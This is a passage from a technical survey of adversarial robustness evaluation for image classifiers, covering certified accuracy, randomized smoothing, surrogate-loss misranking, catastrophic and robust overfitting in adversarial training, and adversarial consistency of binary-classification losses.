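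Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The share stays above one half, and the answer stays "cat", as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, this radius is 0.32.

The evaluator cannot compute p exactly, so they estimate it from a sample and use a lower confidence bound. The certificate therefore holds only with a stated probability. If each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the evaluator should expect at most ten false certificates among 10,000 images, an expected error of at most 0.1 percentage points in the upper bound for R. *SPLITZ* (2024) follows the usual rule and counts an image as certified at ε if the smoothed classifier is right, the image's certified radius exceeds ε and the procedure has not abstained for lack of a clear top class.

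The sampling is slow. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) draws 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image and processes 825 per second, so one image takes two minutes and the full test set takes about two weeks on a single graphics processor. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) uses only 10,000 copies per image and 512 images to limit the computation.

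Fewer copies also mean smaller certificates. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, at a 0.1% failure rate the evaluator can conclude only that p is at least 99.993%, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the limit is 3.2σ.

This makes smoothing a poor fit for the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The corners of that box are 1.74 away from the image, so covering it would require a σ of at least 0.46, nearly half the range from black to white, even if the classifier gave every noisy copy the same label. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) leaves smoothing out of its experiments partly for this reason.

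The upper bound on R also applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network may make an error very close to an image on which the smoothed classifier is robust. An evaluator who attacks the original network and certifies the smoothed one has therefore bounded two different risks, and cannot combine the bounds into an interval.

### The best certificates at 8/255

The highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit appears to be 41.78%. Altstidl and colleagues reached it by training SortNet, a network with a built-in Lipschitz bound, on ten million extra generated images. The network's ordinary accuracy was 54.75%, so its adversarial risk lies between 45.25% and 58.22%. A good attack would raise the lower end of that range.

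AD-CERT has the best result among ReLU networks in a recent comparison. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) tested the method with AutoAttack and α,β-CROWN. The network learns partly by imitating an adversarially trained "teacher" of the same design. The first two rows below show this pair. The other rows show earlier certified training methods, with figures from the 2025 paper on block reflector layers.

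| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Adversarial risk R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% | 58.0% to about 100% |
| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 63.3% to 64.2% |
| SABR | 52.0% | 35.7% | 35.3% | 64.3% to 64.7% |
| TAPS | 49.1% | 34.8% | 34.6% | 65.2% to 65.4% |
| IBP | 48.9% | 35.4% | 35.3% | 64.6% to 64.7% |

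On the four certifiable networks, the attacks missed errors on at most 0.85% of images. That is about as close to the true risk as anyone has come at this limit.

The "about 0%" for the teacher is a rough figure. The verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each, but this would still happen about 5% of the time if it could certify 26% of all images. The interval for the teacher is very wide in any case, and it does not show that the network is weak.

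### Why certifiable networks lose accuracy

Adversarial training minimizes the loss at the points an attack finds, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training minimizes an upper bound, usually the loss at the worst margin that interval bound propagation (IBP) allows. This narrows the interval for the adversarial risk R because loose bounds increase the training loss.

It also penalises the network for errors that cannot happen. Give both ReLUs in the earlier example a weight w, so that the margin is 0.5 + w ReLU(x) − w ReLU(x). The true margin is still 0.5, but the interval bound is 0.5 − w, so training on the bound pushes w towards zero. In a real network, the same units might be useful for telling other images apart. IBP makes many such overestimates in every layer. The easiest way to reduce them is to have smaller weights and fewer units that can switch on or off,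 but this makes the network fit the data less well.

De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that the loosest relaxations have worked best for training, even though they give looser bounds on the risk. The usual explanation is that looser relaxations make the loss change more smoothly with the weights, so it is easier to minimise.

Current methods therefore mix the two losses. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises

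α × (loss at the interval bound) + (1 − α) × (loss at the attacked point)

and leaves it to a slower verifier to find the certificates after training. The weight on the interval bound can be very small. When Melis and colleagues lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose. Certified accuracy rose too at first, then fell sharply.

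Each setting of α gives a different trade-off, so a single pair of ordinary and certified accuracy figures can mislead. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned each method across the whole range and compared the curves. They found that recent progress was smaller than the original papers suggested, especially at larger perturbation limits. The figures that Melis and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are consistent with this finding. From plain IBP to AD-CERT, ordinary accuracy rose by 5 points, while certified accuracy rose from 35.28% to 35.84%, about one standard error on 10,000 images.

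AD-CERT has the narrower interval but can still be less robust than its teacher. Its robust accuracy is at most 36.69%, so the teacher is worse only if AutoAttack missed errors on more than 5 images in every hundred. That would be a lot for an ordinary adversarially trained network, given that a stronger attack found only 2.2 percentage points more errors on MeanSparse. The gap is larger at the top of the leaderboard. SortNet's robust accuracy cannot exceed its ordinary accuracy of 54.75%, so it could beat MeanSparse, at 73.10%, only if every attack so far had missed errors on at least 18 images in every hundred. Attacks have missed more than that on defences with masked gradients, and no certificate rules out a miss of that size for MeanSparse.

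## Ranking and training models on a surrogate adversarial risk

Adversarial training is designed to minimise the surrogate adversarial risk rather than the error rate under attack. This risk is the average, over examples, of the highest surrogate loss that any allowed perturbation can produce. Of two networks, the one with the lower surrogate risk is better by this objective, but it can be far less robust than the other, even if the highest loss is computed exactly for every example.

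### How a lower loss can hide more errors

The table shows the predictions of two binary classifiers, A and B, at the worst point of each perturbation set. With two classes, the cross-entropy and the CW loss have the same worst point, so neither has any loss error here.

| Classifier | Share of inputs | Probability of the correct class | Prediction | Cross-entropy | CW loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
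| A | 90% | 0.49 | Wrong | 0.713 | 0.04 |
| A | 10% | 0.99 | Right | 0.010 | −4.60 |
| B | 100% | 0.51 | Right | 0.673 | −0.04 |

A has an average cross-entropy of 0.643 and an average CW loss of −0.42, compared with 0.673 and −0.04 for B. A does better on both averages, although its adversarial risk is 90% and B's is zero. A's high confidence on the tenth of inputs it classifies correctly outweighs its many narrow errors in these averages, whereas the 0-1 loss does not depend on confidence.

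With ten classes, the average cross-entropy can be lower for a classifier that is wrong on every input than for one that is always right. If a classifier gives the correct class probability 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51 on every input, its average is 0.71. The average is 2.12 for a classifier that is always right but has the same nearly uniform probabilities as the harmless point near input B in the earlier example.

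A loss can therefore be ideal for finding one classifier's errors and still rank two classifiers wrongly. Counting the errors at the points with the lowest margin gives R exactly, but averaging the margins there does not.

### The losses that keep the order

Le and colleagues prove two theorems about this problem for an adversary more general than the usual one. The adversary starts from a finite set of data points, each carrying a share of the total probability, and may move that probability to altered inputs without changing any label. The Wasserstein distance of order p between the old and new distributions can be at most ε. For p = 1 this is the average distance moved, so the adversary may leave half of the probability in place and move the rest by 2ε. For p = 2 it is the root mean square distance. For p = ∞ no probability may move further than ε, which is the usual limit on each input.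 The worst expected loss is then the surrogate adversarial risk. Both theorems hold for every p from 1 to ∞.

One theorem identifies the losses that always rank classifiers as the 0-1 loss does, whatever the data points, the limit and the two classifiers. They are exactly the losses of the form

ℓ = b_y + a × ℓ₀₋₁

where a is a positive constant and b_y may depend on the correct label y but on nothing else. These losses keep the order because the adversary cannot change labels. The b_y terms add the same amount to every classifier's risk, so the surrogate adversarial risk is a times R plus a constant.

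No other loss guarantees the correct ranking. Suppose a loss gives different values to two correct predictions, such as those with probabilities 0.51 and 0.99. Consider one classifier that gets the better value on most inputs but is wrong on the rest, and another that is always correct but gets the worse value everywhere. If the first classifier's errors are rare enough, it ranks higher under this loss. Similar constructions rule out losses that treat some errors as worse than others, or that penalise errors more heavily for one label than for another.

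The theorem shows that only losses as flat as the 0-1 loss rank every pair of classifiers correctly. These losses give an attack no gradient to follow, so any loss that a gradient search can use will misrank some pair.

The other theorem says how bad the misranking can get. It applies if some correct predictions have a lower loss than any error, while other correct predictions have a loss as high as that of the mildest errors. The common losses all meet this condition:

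| Loss | Lower limit for correct predictions | Lower limit for errors | Upper limit for correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, K classes | 0 | ln 2 | ln K |
| CW | None | 0 | 0 |
| DLR | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge, two classes | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For any such loss and any positive ε, there are data points and two classifiers such that the first classifier has no robust errors and the second has a robust error rate arbitrarily close to 100%, yet the second has the lower surrogate adversarial risk. The proof uses a pair much like A and B, but with predictions closer to a tie.

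These are existence results. The classifiers may be any measurable functions, including ones whose output changes at a single isolated point, so the theorems do not establish how often the loss misranks networks trained in practice.

### Misranked networks

Le and colleagues look for models that robust accuracy and cross-entropy rank differently by comparing a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with eight other CIFAR-10 networks. On the ordinary test set, one of the eight had both higher robust accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 at every exponent p they plotted.

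Their second illustration uses one unaltered test image as the reference distribution for each of the eight pairs of networks. They chose each image so that one network misclassifies it, the other is correct at every point they considered, and the network that errs has the lower cross-entropy. The robust error is therefore 100% for the first network and 0% for the second. This confirms that trained networks can produce the extreme case on some image, but an average over thousands of images is much less likely to produce it.

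Even the result on the ordinary test set calls for caution, because the cross-entropies are not exact maxima. Le and colleagues took the higher of the cross-entropies at the original image and at a nearby misclassified image, which their search places just across a decision boundary. The cross-entropy there may be well below the highest in the perturbation set, and a search that tried to maximize cross-entropy might have ranked the two networks differently.

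Their other results show that changing the adversary can reverse a ranking even when the score is the 0-1 loss. When the limit applies to the average distance, a network by Xu and colleagues has 27.69% accuracy and one of the same design by Wang and colleagues has 21.74%. Under the usual limit on each input, their accuracies against the strongest attack in the comparison are 65.84% and 67.46% respectively.

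Durgule compared the cross-entropies of two adversarially trained networks during PGD attacks on pictures of clothing. One was trained with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. Their mean losses at the end of the attack were similar, 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at a limit of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concluded that the mean loss does not reliably distinguish strong networks from weak ones.

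The 60-point gap exaggerates the problem, because Durgule recorded those losses at a limit of 0.1, where the robust accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%. Similar losses therefore went with similar accuracies. The losses may still rank the two networks in the wrong order, though the difference is small. They cover only images that each network classifies correctly before the attack, and the attack succeeded on about 15% of these for the first network and 11% for the second. If Durgule lists the losses in the same order as the networks, the network with the higher loss was more robust.

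### An upper bound from the training loss

The ranking theorems might suggest that a low surrogate adversarial risk says nothing about R, but for the cross-entropy it does give a bound. Every error has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so the cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is at least 1 wherever the classifier is wrong. It is never negative where the classifier is right. It is therefore at least as large as the 0-1 loss at every point, and taking the maximum over each perturbation set and then the average preserves the inequality:

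R ≤ E [ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of cross-entropy(f(x′), y) ] / ln 2

If the surrogate adversarial risk is 0.07, for example, then at most about 10% of inputs have an error within reach.

Robey and colleagues claim that replacing the 0-1 loss with a surrogate in adversarial training "voids all guarantees on the robustness of trained classifiers". They reason that the point with the highest cross-entropy may be classified correctly, like the one near input B, so training on it won't necessarily make the classifier more robust. This conclusion doesn't follow, because lowering the highest loss in the set below 0.69 removes every error in the set, even though an evaluator who checked the prediction only at the highest-loss point would have missed the error.

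The claim is true only in a more limited form, because the bound doesn't restrict the number of errors until the surrogate adversarial risk falls below 0.69. Lowering that risk from 2 to 1 may even increase the number of errors. The bound can also be very loose. If Durgule's mean loss of 0.388 were an exact maximum, the bound would limit the share of errors to 56%, while the attack found about 15%.

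A more serious problem is that in practice that loss is not an exact maximum. The loss at the points an attack finds is only a lower bound on the surrogate adversarial risk. R is at most the surrogate adversarial risk divided by ln 2, but it can be above or below the attack's loss divided by ln 2.

Suppose a two-class classifier has a single input x, and its margin is 1 − 6x + 6x². The original input is x = 0, and the adversary may change it to any value from −1 to 1. The slope of the margin at 0 is −6, so an attack that takes one step of length 1 moves to x = 1.

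| Point | Margin | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy / ln 2 | 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0, the original input | 1 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0 |
| x = 1, which the attack returns | 1 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0 |
| x = 0.5, the exact maximum | −0.5 | 0.97 | 1.41 | 1 |

The exact maximum gives a valid bound, but the value at the attack's point does not, because 0.45 is less than the 0-1 loss of 1. Multiplying the logits by ten lowers the cross-entropy at x = 1 to about 0.00005 but leaves the error unchanged. Training against this attack could bring the loss almost to zero while every input remains vulnerable. The interval bounds used in certified training avoid this failure.

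### Collapse after single-step training

This failure happens in practice. The least compute-intensive form of adversarial training uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step per image. Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-10 and tested two checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training). The best checkpoint is the one that performed best on separate validation images. The figures are accuracies at 8/255.

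| Test attack | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.96% | 75.43% |
| FGSM, as in training | 94.26% | 94.22% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 42.64% | 1.49% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 42.66% | 1.62% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 40.30% | 0.04% |
| Auto-PGD | 41.56% | 0.00% |

By the end of training, the network correctly classifies 94.22% of images under its own training attack and none under Auto-PGD. Its accuracy under the training attack is 19 percentage points higher than on unaltered images, so the attack would have found more errors by returning each image unchanged, which the perturbation set allows. Higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones is a reason to suspect any adversarial training run.

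This happens because the network's weights also determine where the attack lands. Training can lower the loss by removing errors from the perturbation set, or by reshaping the loss surface so that a single step passes over them, as in the example with one coordinate. Reshaping alone would explain why the attack fails, but not why it helps the network classify correctly. It probably helps because FGSM uses the correct label to choose its direction, so the network can learn to predict the label from the perturbation.

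*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares catastrophic overfitting, a collapse in robustness during training, to a backdoor, a pattern that triggers a particular response from a network. According to this explanation, single-step attacks can produce only a restricted range of directions, which the network comes to treat as triggers. The paper also compares remedies over three training runs. Penalising large weights did not prevent the loss of robustness late in training. Clipping the weights helped, but the network could still collapse again at any time. Training with the paper's own method stayed stable.

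The savings from single-step training can be smaller than they look. *SORA* (2026) argues that many fast methods hide a large amount of tuning, which developers often must do to avoid this collapse. Training against several steps makes the collapse less likely, since the network has to mislead the attack repeatedly, but the training loss is still not an upper bound.

### Separate objectives for the attacker and the defender

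Robey and colleagues propose different losses for the attacker and the defender. The attacker minimises the margin, which leaves no loss error. The defender then adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy at the point the attacker finds, because this loss is smooth and bounds the 0-1 loss from above. This makes the game non-zero-sum, since one player's loss is no longer the other's gain.

If the search is exact, it follows that

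R ≤ E [cross-entropy at the lowest margin] / ln 2 ≤ E [highest cross-entropy] / ln 2

Using separate objectives therefore tightens a guarantee that the usual method already has. If the error near input B (cross-entropy 0.80) has the lowest margin in its set, the bound for that input is 1.15 with separate objectives and 3.06 with the usual method. The two bounds are identical when there are only two classes, because both attackers look for the same point. An inexact search invalidates both bounds, regardless of the number of classes.

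To train a network this way, Robey and colleagues use their attack BETA, which runs one search for each wrong class. Their training method, BETA-AT, keeps the point with the lowest margin for each image and takes one training step on the cross-entropy there. A smoother variant uses the points from all the searches and gives more weight to those with lower margins. On CIFAR-10, BETA-AT is considerably slower than ordinary adversarial training because it runs nine searches per image instead of one.

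They compared the method with ordinary PGD training and two common variants. TRADES trains on unaltered images with a penalty for predictions that change under attack, and MART puts more weight on images the network gets wrong. Each cell below gives robust accuracy at the best checkpoint, then at the last. The final column gives the lowest accuracy across five test attacks (FGSM, PGD with 10 and 40 steps, BETA and Auto-PGD).

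| Training method | PGD, 10 steps | Auto-PGD | Lowest of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.74%, 39.90% | 44.36%, 42.62% | 43.64%, 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 47.85%, 42.31% | 43.34%, 41.33% | 43.34%, 40.97% |
| MART, 10 steps | 49.08%, 41.12% | 45.00%, 42.90% | 44.81%, 41.12% |
| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 44.02%, 43.22% | 41.44%, 41.02% | 41.44%, 41.02% |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 45.67%, 45.39% | 44.32%, 44.12% | 44.32%, 44.12% |
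| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 49.96%, 48.67% | 45.27%, 45.25% | 45.27%, 45.25% |

The networks trained with BETA-AT kept nearly all their robustness until the end, while those trained with the other three methods lost some. The size of the loss depends on the attack used to measure it. PGD training dropped by 6.8 points under ten-step PGD but by only 1.7 under Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD found fewer errors than ten-step PGD on the last checkpoint, which is a sign that its search was poor. The lowest of the five results is a better estimate than either attack alone. By that measure, PGD training lost 4.2 points, MART 3.7 and TRADES 2.4. BETA-AT lost at most 0.4.

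BETA-AT does not outperform the other methods in every setting. Under Auto-PGD, its best checkpoint with ten steps is behind MART's and level with that of PGD training, and with five steps it trails all three competitors at both checkpoints. The 20-step version has the highest figures in all three columns, but its training attack had twice as many steps as the competitors'. At equal steps, a developer who stops training at the best checkpoint would gain little from the new objective. The results cover only one network design and include no measure of variation between training runs.

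*A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2025) also lets the two players have separate objectives. It reports that several methods of this kind generally did better than ordinary adversarial training and TRADES. These methods also change how the training algorithm handles the attack, so the gain may have little to do with the choice of loss.

### Does the surrogate cause robust overfitting?

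The decline in robust test accuracy between the best and last checkpoints is called robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter described in 2020. In the PGD training run by Robey and colleagues, robust test accuracy jumped when the learning rate first fell, after 100 passes through the training data, and then declined. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that the robust error on the training images keeps falling during this decline. The effect is much milder with a training perturbation limit of 2/255 than with one of 8/255.

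Robey and colleagues suggest that robust overfitting results from improper surrogates, and that the right objective is enough to remove it. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), presents the same experiment. No one seems to have replicated it independently or tested the explanation directly, and the indirect evidence mostly supports other causes.

*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) tracked cross-entropy and errors on attacked test images over 200 passes through the data. When robust overfitting set in, the cross-entropy on these images rose sharply along with the errors, while the loss on the training set, the only data used for training, was still falling. If the surrogate were misleading the training, one would expect the test cross-entropy to keep improving as the errors increased.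 The pattern looks instead like a failure to generalise from the training images to the test images, which a mismatch between cross-entropy and 0-1 loss on the same image does not explain.

Theoretical work on two classes supports the same point. Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, study networks that do well on ordinary test images and on attacked training images, but poorly on attacked test images. An earlier version, *Towards Understanding Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023), sets the problem in binary classification. In that setting, the same perturbations are worst for both the cross-entropy and the margin, so Robey and colleagues' change of attacker would make no difference if the search were exact. However, a gap in performance between training and test images is not quite the same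 as a decline during training.

*On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) separated the effect of the training images from that of the perturbations added to them. Removing only the perturbations left severe robust overfitting, while removing the images as well greatly reduced it. The paper infers that the ordinary images cause the overfitting. If a badly chosen attack loss were mainly responsible, removing the perturbations it produced should have helped more.

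Many researchers blame the overfitting on memorisation. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reviews evidence that fitting hard training examples lowers the training loss but increases test error. It describes an experiment in which a network trained with TRADES learned to fit attacked images with completely random labels. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) rates each image's difficulty by its average loss during training. It finds that hard images make the overfitting worse and that giving them less influence helps.

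It is less clear which images cause robust overfitting. *Exploring Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, a thesis, attributes it partly to images with a small adversarial loss, which seems to contradict the finding about hard images. The two results may be compatible if they apply to different stages of training or use different measures of difficulty.

Other explanations concern the shape of the loss as a function of the weights. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) points to kinks in the adversarial loss and reduces the overfitting with an algorithm designed for non-smooth functions. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, relate the gap between training and test robustness to the learning rate, the noise in the gradients and the curvature of the loss. A known remedy is to train the network to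 withstand small changes to its weights. They explain that this narrows the gap by reducing the curvature in the directions where it is strongest, and suggest that applying the remedy too strongly interferes with training.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that two simpler remedies, stopping early and averaging the weights over training, also partly alleviate robust overfitting. Neither requires a new loss for the attacker, so a mismatched surrogate can be at most part of the cause.

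Some evidence favours Robey and colleagues. The thesis on robust overfitting also finds that using too weak an attack during training contributes to the problem, and a cross-entropy attack is weak in this sense when it settles on points that don't cause an error. But BETA-AT also runs nine searches per image and uses a different optimiser from PGD training, and either difference could affect overfitting. It may also make training less demanding, because the cross-entropy at the point with the lowest margin is usually below the maximum, and this could reduce overfitting in the same way as a smaller ε.

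Two experiments would help settle the question. One would train two networks with the same targeted searches, number of steps and optimiser, changing only whether the attacker keeps the point with the lowest margin or the one with the highest cross-entropy. The other would train networks on two CIFAR-10 classes, where the two losses agree on the worst point. If ordinary adversarial training still overfits, the mismatch cannot be the cause in the two-class case.

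## When minimising the surrogate also minimises adversarial risk

Le and colleagues proved that no loss with a usable gradient ranks every pair of classifiers correctly, but a perfect ranking isn't necessary for training. A loss is sufficient if driving the surrogate adversarial risk to its minimum also drives adversarial risk to its minimum. Such a loss is called adversarially consistent. For two classes, researchers know exactly which losses are consistent on all data distributions. The hinge loss and cross-entropy are not, although they are consistent on many distributions.

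### Consistency without an adversary

As before, a two-class classifier predicts the sign of a score f(x), and its margin is y f(x). Here a score of zero counts as a prediction of −1, which is more lenient than the strict rule for ties. Training minimises the average of φ(y f(x)) for some loss φ, such as the hinge loss, φ(t) = max(0, 1 − t), or the two-class cross-entropy, φ(t) = ln(1 + e^(−t)).

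If an input has the label +1 with probability η, giving it the score s costs on average

C(η, s) = η φ(s) + (1 − η) φ(−s)

This is the conditional surrogate risk, and C*(η) is its lowest value over all scores. With the hinge loss and η = 0.7, scores of −1, 0, 1 and 2 give risks of 1.4, 1, 0.6 and 0.9. The best score is 1, so the classifier predicts +1, which is also the prediction with the fewest errors.

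A loss is consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of classifiers that drives the surrogate risk to its minimum also drives the ordinary risk to its minimum. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that a convex loss is consistent exactly when it has a negative derivative at zero. The slope of C(η, s) at s = 0 is (2η − 1)φ′(0). If η is above ½ and φ′(0) is negative, this slope is negative, so a small positive score gives a lower C than a score of zero. By convexity, every negative score then gives a higher C than zero does, so the best score has the right sign.

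The hinge loss has slope −1 at zero and the cross-entropy has slope −½, so both are consistent. The perceptron loss, max(0, −t), has a kink at zero and is not consistent. A score of zero gives zero loss whatever the label, so a classifier that scores every input zero minimises the loss but predicts −1 everywhere.

### Why the argument breaks down

This proof handles one input at a time. The surrogate risk is the average of C(η(x), f(x)) over inputs, and if f may be any function, f can take its best value at each input separately. The single-input version of consistency is called calibration, and the two are equivalent in this setting.

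Under attack, the loss at x is the highest value of φ(y f(x′)) over the perturbation set. The score at x′ therefore affects the loss at every input within ε of x′, and the best score for one of those inputs may be bad for another. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that when a single input is considered alone, the lowest conditional risk is the same with and without an attack, because a classifier can give the input's whole neighbourhood the same score.

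The problem arises at inputs with η = ½. Either prediction is wrong half the time there, so the classifier's choice makes no difference without an adversary. But an adversary that can reach both predictions can cause an error whichever label the input has, so the classifier has to make the same prediction across the neighbourhood.

### The condition for two classes

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, proved that this is the only obstacle. They assume that φ is continuous, is never negative, never increases with the margin and approaches zero for large margins. Such a loss is adversarially consistent for every two-class distribution exactly when

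C*(½) < φ(0)

In other words, when an input's label is a coin flip, some other score has to cost less than a score of zero. No convex loss can satisfy this, because convexity gives

½φ(s) + ½φ(−s) ≥ φ(½s − ½s) = φ(0)

| Loss | Formula | φ(0) | C*(½) | Adversarially consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − t) | 1 | 1 | No |
| Cross-entropy | ln(1 + e^(−t)) | 0.69 | 0.69 | No |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^t) | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
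| Shifted sigmoid, shift 1 | 1/(1 + e^(t − 1)) | 0.73 | 0.5 | Yes |
| ρ-margin | 1 up to t = 0, then a straight line down to 0 at t = ρ | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

The sigmoid is not convex, but minimising it still does not guarantee minimal adversarial risk. Its values at s and −s add up to 1, so at η = ½ every score has the same expected loss. Shifting the curve to the right gives scores near zero a high loss for both labels.

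### A sequence that fools the hinge loss

Suppose both classes are equally common and spread uniformly over the same ball of radius ε. Each point in the ball is then equally likely to have either label, so the lowest possible adversarial risk is ½, which a classifier achieves by always predicting +1.

Now suppose that, for each n = 1, 2, 3, …, the n-th classifier in a sequence gives the score 1/n everywhere except at the centre of the ball, where it gives −1/n. Every input is within ε of the centre, so the adversary can cause an error on any input labelled +1 by moving it there. An input labelled −1 is already misclassified unless it is at the centre, in which case the slightest move causes an error. The adversarial risk is therefore 1 for every n.

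The worst margin is −1/n for both labels, so the hinge surrogate adversarial risk is 1 + 1/n. The lowest possible value of this risk is 1, because C*(½) = 1 and an adversary cannot lower the risk. The surrogate risk of the sequence therefore approaches its minimum, even though an adversary can cause an error on every input.

| Classifier | Hinge surrogate adversarial risk | ρ-margin surrogate adversarial risk (ρ = 1) | Adversarial risk |
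|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| n = 10 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| n = 1,000 | 1.001 | 1 | 1 |
| Score 1 everywhere | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The hinge loss allows a good solution here, because the constant score 1 also minimises it. Cross-entropy is worse because its expected loss at η = ½ is lowest only at a score of zero. Minimising it therefore pushes every score in the ball towards zero, where a tiny change in the score is enough to change the prediction. The constant score 1 has a cross-entropy risk of 0.81, compared with a minimum of 0.69.

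The limit of the sequence, a score of zero everywhere, predicts −1 everywhere and has an adversarial risk of ½. It minimises both the surrogate risk and the adversarial risk, so comparing only exact minimisers would not reveal the problem. Without an adversary, that comparison is enough to establish consistency.

Ordinary errors do not contribute to the failure. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) bounds the gap between adversarial risk and the lowest possible ordinary risk. The gap is at least half the sum of the classifier's excess ordinary risk and the probability that an input has both predictions within the attacker's reach, and at most the full sum. In the ball, those two quantities are 0 and 1, and the gap is ½.

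This version of the counterexample comes from Frank's *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*. Frank and Niles-Weed set ε to twice the ball's radius so that every input could reach any other, but it is enough for every input to reach the centre.

### How the ρ-margin loss avoids the problem

Under the ρ-margin loss, an input whose two labels are equally likely has an expected loss of 1 at a score of zero and ½ at a score of ρ or −ρ. For every η, the scores that minimise the expected loss are at least ρ away from zero. The surrogate risk of the sequence above is always at least 1, twice the minimum, so the sequence is not evidence against this loss.

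The general proof combines the same idea with a result about whether the adversary or the classifier moves first. When the adversary moves first, it shifts each input by at most ε to produce two altered class distributions, and the classifier then responds as well as it can. The lowest achievable risk is the same as when the classifier moves first, both for the 0-1 loss and for the surrogates the theorem covers.

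Let the data be altered by a fixed best attack of this kind. If a sequence of classifiers drives the surrogate adversarial risk to its minimum, then in the limit it also minimises the surrogate risk on the altered data, and no other attack can raise its surrogate loss further. The first property carries over to the 0-1 loss by ordinary consistency. The second carries over if the scores on the altered data stay away from zero. Suppose an altered input has a correct score of at least c > 0, and the worst point within reach has almost the same loss as that input. Then the worst point cannot be on the wrong side of zero, because φ(0) exceeds φ(c) by a fixed amount. This step fails with the hinge loss, because scores of 1/n and −1/n have nearly equal losses but give opposite predictions.

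For the ρ-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed also give a direct bound. Write S for the surrogate adversarial risk, and S_min and R_min for the lowest values that any classifier can achieve. Then

R − R_min ≤ S − S_min

The surrogate loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so R ≤ S. The minimum of each risk is the same if the adversary moves before the classifier is chosen. Since the lowest conditional risk is the smaller of η and 1 − η for both losses, R_min = S_min. Subtracting these minimums from the two sides of R ≤ S gives R − R_min ≤ S − S_min. The two sides of this bound are equal for a classifier whose only scores are ρ and −ρ, so the bound would not hold in general if the right side were multiplied by a constant smaller than 1.

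Frank and Niles-Weed expect minimising this risk to be an effective way to minimise adversarial risk, but that is less clear when the network is trained with gradients. The attack can still minimise the margin directly. But the loss is flat wherever the margin is negative, so the network gets no gradient from an example that the attack has caused it to misclassify. The shifted sigmoid has some slope everywhere, but very little for badly misclassified examples. Convex losses keep a substantial slope on those examples, so developers have a good reason for using them.

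### Claims and corrections

It took several attempts to reach this theorem. In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) showed that no convex loss is calibrated for adversarial risk when the classifiers are linear. They proposed some non-convex losses that are calibrated, and concluded that these were also consistent.

Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, showed that this conclusion was wrong. They also found that the calibration condition was too weak, because it compared the loss at two margins but needed to hold for a range of margins. Bao and colleagues withdrew the consistency claim in a 2021 corrigendum.

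An experiment by Awasthi and colleagues shows how calibration can mislead. The inputs lie uniformly on a circle of radius 1, the adversary can move them by 0.71, and the classifier is a straight line through the centre. In the top-left quarter of the circle, 25% of the labels differ from the majority label. Labels in the rest of the circle are certain.

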